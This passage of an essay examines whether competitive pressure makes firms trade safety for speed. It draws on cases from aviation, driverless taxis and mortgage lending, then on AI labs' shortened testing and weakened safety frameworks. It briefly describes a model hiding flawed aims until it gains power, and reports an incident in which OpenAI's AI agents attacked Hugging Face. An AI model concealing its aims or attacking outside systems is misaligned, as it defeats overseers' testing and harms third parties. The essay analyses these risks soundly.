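A more basic problem is that everyone in the experiment had a rival. Unsafe moves paid more than Safe ones in every round, whatever the opponent did, so many people might have chosen them just for the money. Without a group that played alone for similar rewards, the experiment can't show that competition made anyone less careful. A stronger test would include such a group and give some of the competing players a head start at random. If the players who started behind took more risks, being behind would probably be the cause.

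## Whether speed beat caution in other industries

Unlike the players in the £2 race, boards in other industries have had to answer to customers, investors and staff when deciding whether to hurry. Their companies' experience helps test whether caution causes delay and whether arriving first is worth much more than arriving second, both of which the racing argument assumes.

### How often the first firm stays in front

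Until the early 1990s, most research supported the idea that companies benefit from entering a market first. Many of the studies used a database called PIMS, in which businesses described their own history. Those that called themselves pioneers had an average market share of 29%, and almost half were market leaders.

Golder and Tellis (1993) argued in *Pioneer Advantage* that these figures came only from survivors, because PIMS left out firms that had failed. PIMS also relied on one person in each business to say whether it was "one of the pioneers", and 52% of businesses claimed to be, including some that competed with each other.

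Golder and Tellis identified the first firm to sell in each of 36 product categories, using what journalists and other observers wrote as each market developed. They counted that firm as a failure if its original brand was no longer on sale in the category. They also looked at the early leader, the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
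| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still or now leading the market | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered their markets an average of 13 years after the pioneer. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average was five years. Miller Lite, which an earlier study treated as the first light beer, came 14 years after Trommer's Red Letter. About 30 manufacturers were already in the copier business when Xerox entered it in 1959.

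Failed pioneers account for about half of the difference from earlier studies, since surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19%. Golder and Tellis think the rest probably came from successful firms that wrongly remembered being first. Their choice of markets doesn't seem to explain the difference. They deliberately included seven markets that people associate with a famous pioneer, such as Xerox or Polaroid, and the real pioneer still led only two of them.

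The table makes waiting look better than it was, though. Early leaders had by definition already beaten their rivals, so it isn't surprising that most of them did well, and the table leaves out firms that waited and failed. The study covered about 500 brands in 50 categories, so a brand picked at random would lead its market about 10% of the time, and pioneers led 11% of the time. On this rough comparison, being first neither helped nor hurt much. Market share also doesn't show the money a pioneer may have made while it had the market to itself, even if it later failed.

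Which company counts as first also depends on how broadly the market is defined. Xerox entered the copier market late but was early in selling plain-paper copiers. Golder and Tellis deliberately used broad categories because otherwise the leader of any niche could claim to have pioneered it.

Later research has tried to explain when pioneers lose. According to *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, they do better where customers want variety and worse where customers care more about quality. They also have smaller market shares and fail more often where later entrants can use much better technology. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) gives the example of Gillette, which overtook Star, the pioneer of the safety razor, by continually improving its product. Tellis told the Los Angeles Times in 1996 that seeing that a market will be big and continuing to invest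 in it matter more than rushing in first.

Quality matters a great deal in AI and the technology improves quickly, so this evidence is a reason to doubt that arriving first brings a lasting commercial advantage. It is weaker evidence on whether careful developers can win. The late entrants that overtook pioneers did so by spending heavily on production and marketing, and nothing suggests that they were late because they had been testing for dangers. They were also years behind, while the leading AI developers are weeks or months apart. Product markets also can't show whether recursive self-improvement would make a lead permanent, because products such as razors don't help design their successors.

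### The first jet airliner

In May 1952 the British manufacturer de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service. Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707, didn't carry paying passengers until October 1958.

De Havilland gained little from its lead. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people on board. The British authorities withdrew the aircraft's airworthiness certificate. To find the cause, government engineers put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside it to simulate repeated flights, until it burst. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal near the corner of an opening in the cabin.

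A redesigned Comet began flying across the Atlantic in October 1958, about three weeks before the 707, so de Havilland was first on that route too. But airlines preferred the 707. De Havilland built a little over 100 Comets of all types, while Boeing sold more than 1,000 707s, including a shorter-range version. By 1960 a rival had taken over de Havilland.

The evidence that de Havilland lost because it cut corners is weak. The company had tested a section of fuselage for fatigue, and it survived many thousands of simulated flights. But an earlier test at very high pressure had strengthened the metal in that section, so it lasted far longer than the aircraft in service did. The public inquiry didn't find de Havilland negligent. The company took precautions and still missed a danger, which is a risk of being first even for a careful firm.

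Boeing learned about that danger without suffering accidents of its own. Its engineers designed the 707's fuselage so that a crack would stop before it tore the cabin open. But Boeing also had advantages that didn't come from waiting. It had experience with large jet bombers, and a US Air Force order for jet tankers spread the cost of development. The 707 also carried far more passengers than the Comet and could fly further. The case shows that a six-year lead can disappear, but it doesn't show that Boeing won because it waited.

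### When Boeing fell behind

Half a century later, Boeing was under pressure. In December 2010, its European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling aircraft with new engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering replacing its own best seller, the 737, with a completely new aircraft. In July 2011, American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. The next month, Boeing's board approved a quicker and cheaper option: putting new engines on the existing 737 and calling it the 737 MAX.

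The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and the pilots' manuals didn't mention it. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training.

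JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Before both crashes, a bad reading from one sensor led the flight-control software, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

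Competition was part of the explanation for the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) discusses competitive pressure in its history of the aircraft. Security Management's *U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX* lists production pressures first among the five themes in the committee's findings. But the committee also blamed bad engineering assumptions, Boeing's concealment of problems and weak oversight by the FAA. It did not think any single failure had caused the crashes, according to Levin (2020) in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*. Staff working for the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report. Nobody can test how much difference competition from the A320neo made.

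For seven years, Boeing's decision to hurry the MAX looked right. Boeing took around 5,000 orders for it before the crashes, and many of those would probably have gone to Airbus if Boeing had spent those years on an all-new aircraft. After the crashes, regulators grounded the MAX, Boeing's best-selling jet, for 20 months in the United States, and Boeing lost billions of dollars. Airbus delivered more aircraft than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025. Boeing survived, and the MAX is flying again, with thousands still on order. The crashes killed 346 passengers and crew, who had no part in the decision to hurry.

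The precaution Boeing left out was cheap by comparison. The aircraft already carried two of the sensors, and after the crashes Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare their readings. Doing this from the start wouldn't have taken much time, although Boeing might have had to give up its promise about pilot training.

With the MAX, Boeing resembled the laggard in some race models, which takes risks because it will otherwise lose. Airbus also hurried, putting the A320neo into service about five years after its launch. The A320neo has had no comparable disaster, so moving quickly did not make one inevitable.

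### Three attempts at a driverless taxi

Self-driving cars are closer to AI development in one respect, because companies have had to test systems whose behaviour they couldn't fully predict.

Uber's managers believed that whoever first ran driverless taxis could undercut Uber's whole business. In March 2018 one of the company's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but its software repeatedly reclassified her and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests and had reduced the number of employees in each test car from two to one. The employee in this car was looking at her phone. Federal investigators put her inattention first among the causes but also criticised Uber's safety culture.

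Uber stopped testing for nine months and sold its self-driving division at the end of 2020. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, was expanding quickly in 2023. In August California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to run paid driverless taxis in San Francisco at all hours. In October another driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of holding back footage of the dragging. Cruise's chief executive resigned the next month. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion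 on it.

Waymo is the company that lasted, and by early 2026 it was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities. It had expanded slowly, testing for years around Phoenix before it opened a fully driverless service to the public there in 2020. Like its rivals, it has made mistakes in public. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

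Waymo had other advantages besides the caution that people often credit for its success. It began inside Google in 2009, years before Uber or Cruise had a self-driving programme. Its parent company could pay for more than a decade of losses, which Uber, then unprofitable itself, could not. General Motors gave cost and growing competition as its reasons for giving up on Cruise, and might have closed it eventually even without the accident. The case suggests that a company with an early start and plenty of money can be careful without losing to faster rivals. Waymo could be careful because it had the spare resources Scott Alexander describes, but the leading AI developers have already committed most of theirs.

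### Mortgages for someone else to worry about

The best support for the racing argument comes from American mortgage lending before 2008. For several years, lenders that kept their standards lost business to lenders that lowered theirs.

Mortgage lenders competed over loans such as the option ARM, an adjustable-rate mortgage that lets borrowers pay less than the interest they owe and adds the shortfall to their debt. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the official American report on the 2008 crisis, the volume of these loans rose nearly fourfold in a short time. Two of the biggest lenders, Countrywide and Washington Mutual, had redesigned them so that borrowers' payments could jump sooner and further. Both kept making the loans as evidence grew that more borrowers were paying only the minimum and falling deeper into debt.

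Washington Mutual looked for ways to sell more option ARMs in a study that HousingWire dates to 2003. The study found that few customers asked for these loans and that many of the company's own brokers thought they were bad for borrowers. But option ARMs were the company's most profitable mortgages, and they came to make up more than half of its new lending.

Wells Fargo refused to offer them. John Stumpf, its chief executive, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the decision was hard and that "we did lose revenue, and we did lose volume". A columnist at Fortune (2007) recalled that Wells was nowhere near competitive when he wanted a mortgage in 2004. He assumed the bank was slow and borrowed from a rival. Customers may have no way to tell a careful firm from a slow one. Wells wasn't consistently careful, since it made plenty of other high-risk loans.

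Other firms relaxed their standards to keep up, as in the example of the fish farmers' lake. Richard Bowen, a banker at Citigroup, said the company decided to "hold our nose" and buy loans based on incomes that borrowers had merely stated, because it wanted to stay in business. The government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loosened their standards as they lost market share to Wall Street.

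Some of the people in charge saw the danger. Angelo Mozilo, who ran Countrywide, wrote to his executives in September 2004 that falling credit standards could have "catastrophic consequences", according to National Mortgage Professional's *FCIC Report*. He later told them to slow the growth of Countrywide's bank if they couldn't find enough suitable loans, but the growth didn't slow.

A few firms left the market. The investment company PIMCO was one of the largest managers of CDOs, which are securities assembled from pieces of other debt, including mortgages. *The Madness*, another chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes how PIMCO announced it would take on no new deals, partly because the underlying loans were getting worse. An executive at a competitor, Maxim Group, told an industry conference that abandoning a viable deal for moral reasons was "a cop-out".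 Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later stopped paying interest to some investors, and the other six fell to junk status.

When house prices fell, the lenders' positions reversed. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history, and Countrywide was running out of money when Bank of America bought it. Wells Fargo, which had been able to put up with losing market share for about four years, was strong enough to buy Wachovia, a larger bank that had bought another big option ARM lender. Wells Fargo went on to become the country's largest mortgage lender.

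That lender, Golden West, also shows that a careful firm's long record of good results may not reveal how its loans will do in a kind of crash that hasn't happened yet. It had sold option ARMs for decades, kept the loans on its own books, and simulated sharp moves in interest rates and house prices. Its losses were low for the industry, and its former head told the Commission that for 25 years the loans performed just as the simulations showed. After Wachovia bought the company and the housing market turned, losses on the loans rose steeply.

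Most of the damage fell on people who had made none of these decisions. *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* counts 26 million people unemployed or underemployed, four million foreclosures and $11 trillion in lost personal wealth.

### Ratings that took years to fail

Credit rating agencies faced the same competition in a purer form, because they didn't lend money. They judged how likely a security was to pay out, and many investors would buy only securities with the top rating, triple-A. The banks that created the securities chose which agency to use and paid only if they accepted its rating, so a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another agency.

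Gary Witt, a former manager at Moody's, one of the three main credit rating agencies, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that banks threatened "all of the time" to take their business elsewhere. Another former employee, Richard Michalek, said that the threat of losing business changed the agency's judgement even when the bank didn't carry it out. The pressure also left analysts less time. They had once spent six weeks or even two months rating a CDO, but the bankers behind one later deal gave them three or four days. Moody's published its methods, and committees assigned the ratings, but concern for market share could influence whole committees. The president of Moody's at the time and its chief executive both denied that this concern had taken priority over the quality of the ratings.

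Standard & Poor's, the main rival of Moody's, had similar worries. In a May 2004 email that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later released, an S&P employee wrote that the agency had just lost a huge mortgage deal to Moody's. The employee suggested that S&P could live with losing several deals over rating criteria, but not with a loss this large.

In an internal memo in October 2007, Andrew Kimball, the chief credit officer of Moody's, wrote that rating agencies should compete mainly on the quality of their ratings, but that quality was the weakest competitive factor because it took so long to measure. In some parts of the market, customers penalised quality by giving their business to whichever agency demanded the least protection against losses in return for a top rating. Moody's managers had goals for market coverage, revenue, outreach, analytical tools and ratings quality.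 Quality was the only one Moody's could not yet measure when it decided their bonuses.

Moody's eventually downgraded to junk most of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. It and Standard & Poor's later paid large settlements to American authorities, but they are still the two biggest rating agencies in the world. No careful agency was ready to replace them, and one would have struggled to get any business because issuers still paid for the ratings of their own securities.

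### When the market punishes haste

The cases differ in how long the harm took to appear and in who held the losses when it did.

| Case | Time before the harm was clear | Who held the losses | What happened to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | Under two years | Passengers, then the maker | Lost its lead for good |
| 737 MAX | About two years | Passengers, then the maker | Lost billions but survived |
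| Uber and Cruise | Minutes to weeks | People on the road, then the firms | Both left the business |
| Option ARMs | Several years | Borrowers, lenders and the public | Gained share, then collapsed |
| Credit ratings | Several years | Investors and the public | Kept their position |

Haste was expensive for a firm when the resulting harm was visible, quick and traceable to it. When the harm was slow or fell mostly on others, firms profited from haste for years, and the rating agencies may have profited overall.

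The mortgage industry allows a closer test, because the delay before the loans went bad was about the same for lenders and rating agencies. Washington Mutual and Countrywide kept many of their riskiest loans, and neither remained independent. Moody's owned none of the securities it rated and kept its business. The delay let both kinds of firm profit from haste for a while, but their fate afterwards depended mostly on whether they bore the losses themselves. Delay also matters to decision-makers, who can collect several years of bonuses before a firm fails.

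Tesla is a harder case for the pattern. Drivers have died while using its Autopilot driver-assistance system, and those deaths were visible and quick. Yet Tesla has done far better than Uber's or Cruise's self-driving business, probably because the harm was hard to trace, or at least because people disagreed about the cause. Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive and take over when necessary. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a death in 2019, and the driver the rest. Tesla also makes money from selling cars, so it could absorb costs that might have ended a company with no other product. Tesla fits the pattern only if "traceable" means that people agree on whom to blame.

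A similar disagreement kept the 737 MAX flying after its first crash. Boeing's defenders blamed the pilots and the airline's maintenance. The FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, came less than five months after the first.

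Companies were sometimes punished even when they hadn't been careless. De Havilland lost the market because of a flaw that its own tests had missed. The prospect of punishment also didn't prevent haste at Boeing, where everyone knew what a design fault could do to an aircraft manufacturer. If a manager thinks that a disaster is unlikely but that losing customers to Airbus is certain, a heavy penalty for disaster may not change the manager's decision much.

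These five cases also can't show how often rushing succeeds. They are well known because something went wrong, and companies that rushed a product without trouble rarely become case studies. Golder and Tellis found the same problem in PIMS, though there the missing cases were failures rather than successes. Estimating a rate would require listing every firm in an industry that faced a choice between speed and caution before looking at the outcomes. The conditions these cases point to are more useful than the count of winners and losers.

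The firms in these cases also worked under different rules. Aircraft manufacturers need a certificate before they can sell anything, and an independent body investigates every serious crash. Mortgage lenders had much weaker supervision. House prices also grew strongly in Canada but fell only modestly and temporarily in 2009, and researchers cited by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission attributed this partly to tighter lending standards. So some of the difference between aviation and mortgages may come from regulation rather than from how quickly the harm appears.

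### Which kind of harm AI does

AI can do both sorts of harm. If a model writes bad code or misunderstands its instructions, the customer usually notices quickly and knows which company to complain to, so the developer should lose business over such faults.

Responsibility is harder to establish when someone misuses a model than it was in the Tempe crash, where the company's name was on the car. An attack that kills people would be visible at once, but investigators might never find out which model the attacker had used to plan it, or whether the attacker needed the help. If several companies sell similar models, each can argue that the attacker would have used another one.

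A hidden flaw in a model's aims would be more like a bad triple-A rating. The model might behave well in tests and for years of ordinary use, and fail only when it has more power or meets an untested situation. Until then, a developer that skipped the search for such flaws would look no worse than one that spent months on it, so Kimball's complaint about ratings would apply almost word for word.

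In the worst case, where a catastrophe killed a large part of humanity, the cause might be obvious, but no market would be left in which those responsible could lose business. Wells Fargo benefited from caution because it was still in business after its competitors failed, and a careful AI developer couldn't count on that. Competition is therefore least likely to prevent the harms that most worry supporters of a slowdown.

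Smaller accidents could change this if they come early enough. Aviation became safer partly because crashes were frequent, limited in size and thoroughly investigated, which let Boeing learn from the Comet. AI developers might learn in the same way from an accident serious enough to frighten customers and clear enough to trace. But Golden West had 25 years of reassuring results before its loans went bad, and the first serious failure of a very capable AI system may not be small.

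## How competition changed AI developers' safety commitments

Before 2008, Citigroup bought loans it distrusted because it wanted to stay in business. If AI developers are under the same competitive pressure, we would expect them to respond to rivals by releasing models sooner than planned, testing them for less time and weakening their safety promises. Examples of each have appeared since 2022, although the developers often had other reasons too.

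### The chatbot Google held back

Google had a capable chatbot well before ChatGPT appeared. In May 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to make it available to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives turned them down, saying at least once that the program didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. In August 2022 Google began letting small groups try LaMDA, but only in a few restricted demonstrations.

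OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and a million people signed up within five days. According to the New York Times, OpenAI's executives had feared that another company would release a chatbot first, and staff had ChatGPT ready 13 days after getting the order.

Google's managers at first defended their caution. At a staff meeting in December, Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, said that Google had to move more conservatively than a startup because mistakes would harm its reputation more. By January the company planned to speed up. The New York Times described a presentation in which Google proposed a "green lane" for faster ethics reviews and said it would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

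Bloomberg reported that some employees who tried Bard early had asked Google not to launch it, and that the manager in charge of ethics reviews had overruled members of her team who thought it wasn't ready. She replied that she had added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who chose a limited, experimental launch with extra safeguards.

This is one of the clearest cases of a rival pushing a cautious developer to move faster. But Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce its revenue from search advertising. ChatGPT's success also showed Google that millions of people would tolerate a chatbot that made things up, so the risk to its reputation was probably smaller than its managers had feared. The standards Google relaxed mostly concerned false or offensive answers rather than catastrophic harm.

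Google was also still one of the three leading developers in late 2026, although some important staff had left because of its caution. In 2024 it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion for a deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer and De Freitas back.

Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude in 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up the field. It released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Once ChatGPT was out, holding Claude back did much less to slow the race, so concern about racing was no longer much reason to wait.

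### From months of testing to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper's sources, eight people who knew about the testing, blamed competition. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and one of them said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week.

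OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the report, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests had to keep up with "this faster cadence". OpenAI said it would also continue slower tests led by experts.

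Automation justifies shorter testing if the time is saved on tests a computer can run, but it does little to address the concern of the tester who needed two months to find what GPT-4 could do. However, o3 resembled models that OpenAI had already tested, so its testers may have had less to discover. METR, one of the outside groups that tested o3, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time, and nobody outside OpenAI can say what a longer test would have found.

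The number of tests is also a poor measure of care. Anthropic originally planned a full round of tests every three months. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company extended the interval to six months in October 2024 because the shorter one had made its teams test often instead of thoroughly.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Written promises are easier to compare than testing times. OpenAI published its founding principles in a Charter in 2018. Since 2023 the leading developers have also published safety frameworks that name the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the precautions they will take if a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) all take rivals into account.

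| Document | What rivals do | What the developer says it will do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A careful project comes close to building AGI first | "stop competing with and start assisting this project" |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", under certain conditions |
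| Google DeepMind's framework, April 2026 | Similarly capable models are available with few safeguards | Treat the risk its own release adds as "likely low" |
| Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | Other developers don't follow its recommendations for the industry | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so its Charter promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was close to building AGI first. Typically, this would mean a project with a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. In the 2013 race model, keeping this promise would remove the follower, so the leader would no longer have to give up safety to stay ahead. But OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor's values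 were good enough, and if several developers were almost level, none would clearly be about to build AGI first.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company's newer statements leave the promise out. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out what the company stands for. Euronews (2026) noticed that it doesn't mention stepping aside for anyone. The text describes OpenAI as a much larger force in the world than it used to be and promises openness about any later changes to the principles.

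OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to take fewer precautions in response to a rival's behaviour. OpenAI reasons that if a rival released a dangerous model without safeguards, the risk to the world would rise whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would achieve less. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism, and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The clause could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone.

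OpenAI did attach conditions. It must first confirm "rigorously" that the rival has released or developed such a system. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". Two companies that both obeyed this last condition couldn't repeatedly undercut each other, because neither could make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But the condition does much less to stop both from lowering their safeguards toward those of a third company that has almost none.

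The condition about overall risk is also easier to meet than it sounds. Each of the thousand fish farmers could say that his own waste makes no meaningful difference, but if they all reason that way, they will ruin the lake. AI misuse can be different because someone who wants help with an attack needs only one model that will give it. If an equally good model is freely available without safeguards, another one may add little risk.

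That reasoning is weaker for a model that pursues its own aims, because running a second unsafe system is no less dangerous when a rival already runs one. Google DeepMind lists the safeguards on other public models among its considerations when a model could be misused, but not when it decides whether to deploy a model that can automate AI research. The clause in OpenAI's framework covers every category the company tracks, including AI that can improve itself.

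In an earlier version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the whole framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company left this out of the corresponding paragraph in the April 2026 version, but still warned there that some precautions will protect society only if every relevant developer takes them. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the update an improvement overall, partly because it added earlier warning levels for some risks, but criticized the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

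### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now separates the precautions it will take whatever happens from the stronger ones it thinks the whole industry needs.

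Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. But it added that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the pledge before any careless rival had overtaken it, because it expected to face this pressure later.

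The pledge had been weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes an escape clause that grew over time. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its precautions if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or soon would, without equivalent protections. Under version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker precautions and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from strong precautions that it might relax if rivals were careless.

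Anthropic also had reasons besides competition to change its policy. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had reached a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive precautions or a pause. Some of the precautions were also very hard to achieve, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model. Anthropic kept all its existing protections when it changed the policy.

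Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, but accepted that it was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself. A dissatisfied commenter on the forum LessWrong, where a copy was posted, called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to be honest about that than to maintain a pledge it wouldn't honor. But they worried that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, since breaking the old pledge would have caused far more of an outcry than publishing a report that admits the risk is too high.

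By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4, in which Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If only Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and no competitor will soon catch up, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A model counts as highly capable if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it is a plausible cause of a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

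That leaves out the case that most worries people who believe in the trap, where several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in that case but does not promise to. In the 2013 model too, a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A promise to be careful if everyone else is suits a stag hunt. Such promises could reinforce one another if developers could verify that rivals were keeping them. Otherwise, each company could wait for the others to go first.

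### Can competition raise standards?

Amodei predicts a "race to the top," in which good practices spread for some of the same reasons that bad ones do. He says job candidates, customers and the media put pressure on rivals to match a good practice, and he expects rivals to adopt published safety techniques. He concedes that this approach works better for a leading company, and that such a company speeds up the whole field.

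Safety frameworks are the best test so far of how competition affects safety commitments, because anyone can see which developers have published one and when. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) came out three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published the third framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By March 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve published frameworks.

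Twelve companies published safety frameworks within eighteen months, which is quick for a voluntary practice that costs money, and the dates suggest that governments were a large part of the reason. In autumn 2023 the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit, and OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework a few days before the summit began. Nine of the twelve companies published only after the Seoul promise, which set the next summit, in February 2025, as the deadline. In December 2025 METR still counted twelve companies, none of them Chinese, and eight of the companies that had promised a framework were missing.

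Anthropic's example probably still mattered. METR had proposed the idea, but Anthropic showed that a leading company could adopt it and stay in business. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and that these frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws can apply to companies that would not have responded to pressure from job candidates or customers.

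Publishing a framework is also easier than delaying a model, and companies can copy each other's loopholes as easily as their precautions. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024, and OpenAI published a similar clause six months later. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as an excuse to drop their commitments to pause, without copying the public risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

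Anthropic's policy also includes a promise to race to the top. If a competitor finds a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay development to do so. The promise should help precautions spread when they are easy to adopt, but the argument that cautious developers lose to faster ones is mainly about precautions that take time.

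Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. He likes the effect of safety practices on recruiting, but suspects that some candidates praise a practice just to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other employers to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. The misunderstanding does no harm if those employers improve their practices, but it makes Amodei's anecdotes weaker evidence that recruits choose employers for their safety practices.

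### Pressure or a change of mind?

A company may weaken a promise because rivals are catching up or because it now thinks the danger is smaller, and the new wording could be the same in either case. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the company has changed its advice to everyone or only its own plans. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still recommends that the whole industry take strong precautions, but no longer promises to take all of them alone. This suggests that the change came from competition, or at least from the disadvantage of acting alone, rather than from a lower estimate of the risk.

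Developers justified other changes with arguments about the risk itself. In 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its framework, saying that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide solutions. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that its current level of security did not have to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees would be capable of stealing a model and that the main dangers at that level didn't depend on theft. Both explanations are reasonable, but Anthropic made its change eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under those security rules. An approaching release gives a company a reason to find such an argument convincing, so the timing can raise suspicion even when the argument is sound.

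In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its safeguards and paused some of its training while its rivals were still racing, which competition can't easily explain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the change to an incident in which its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds the company had drafted years earlier.

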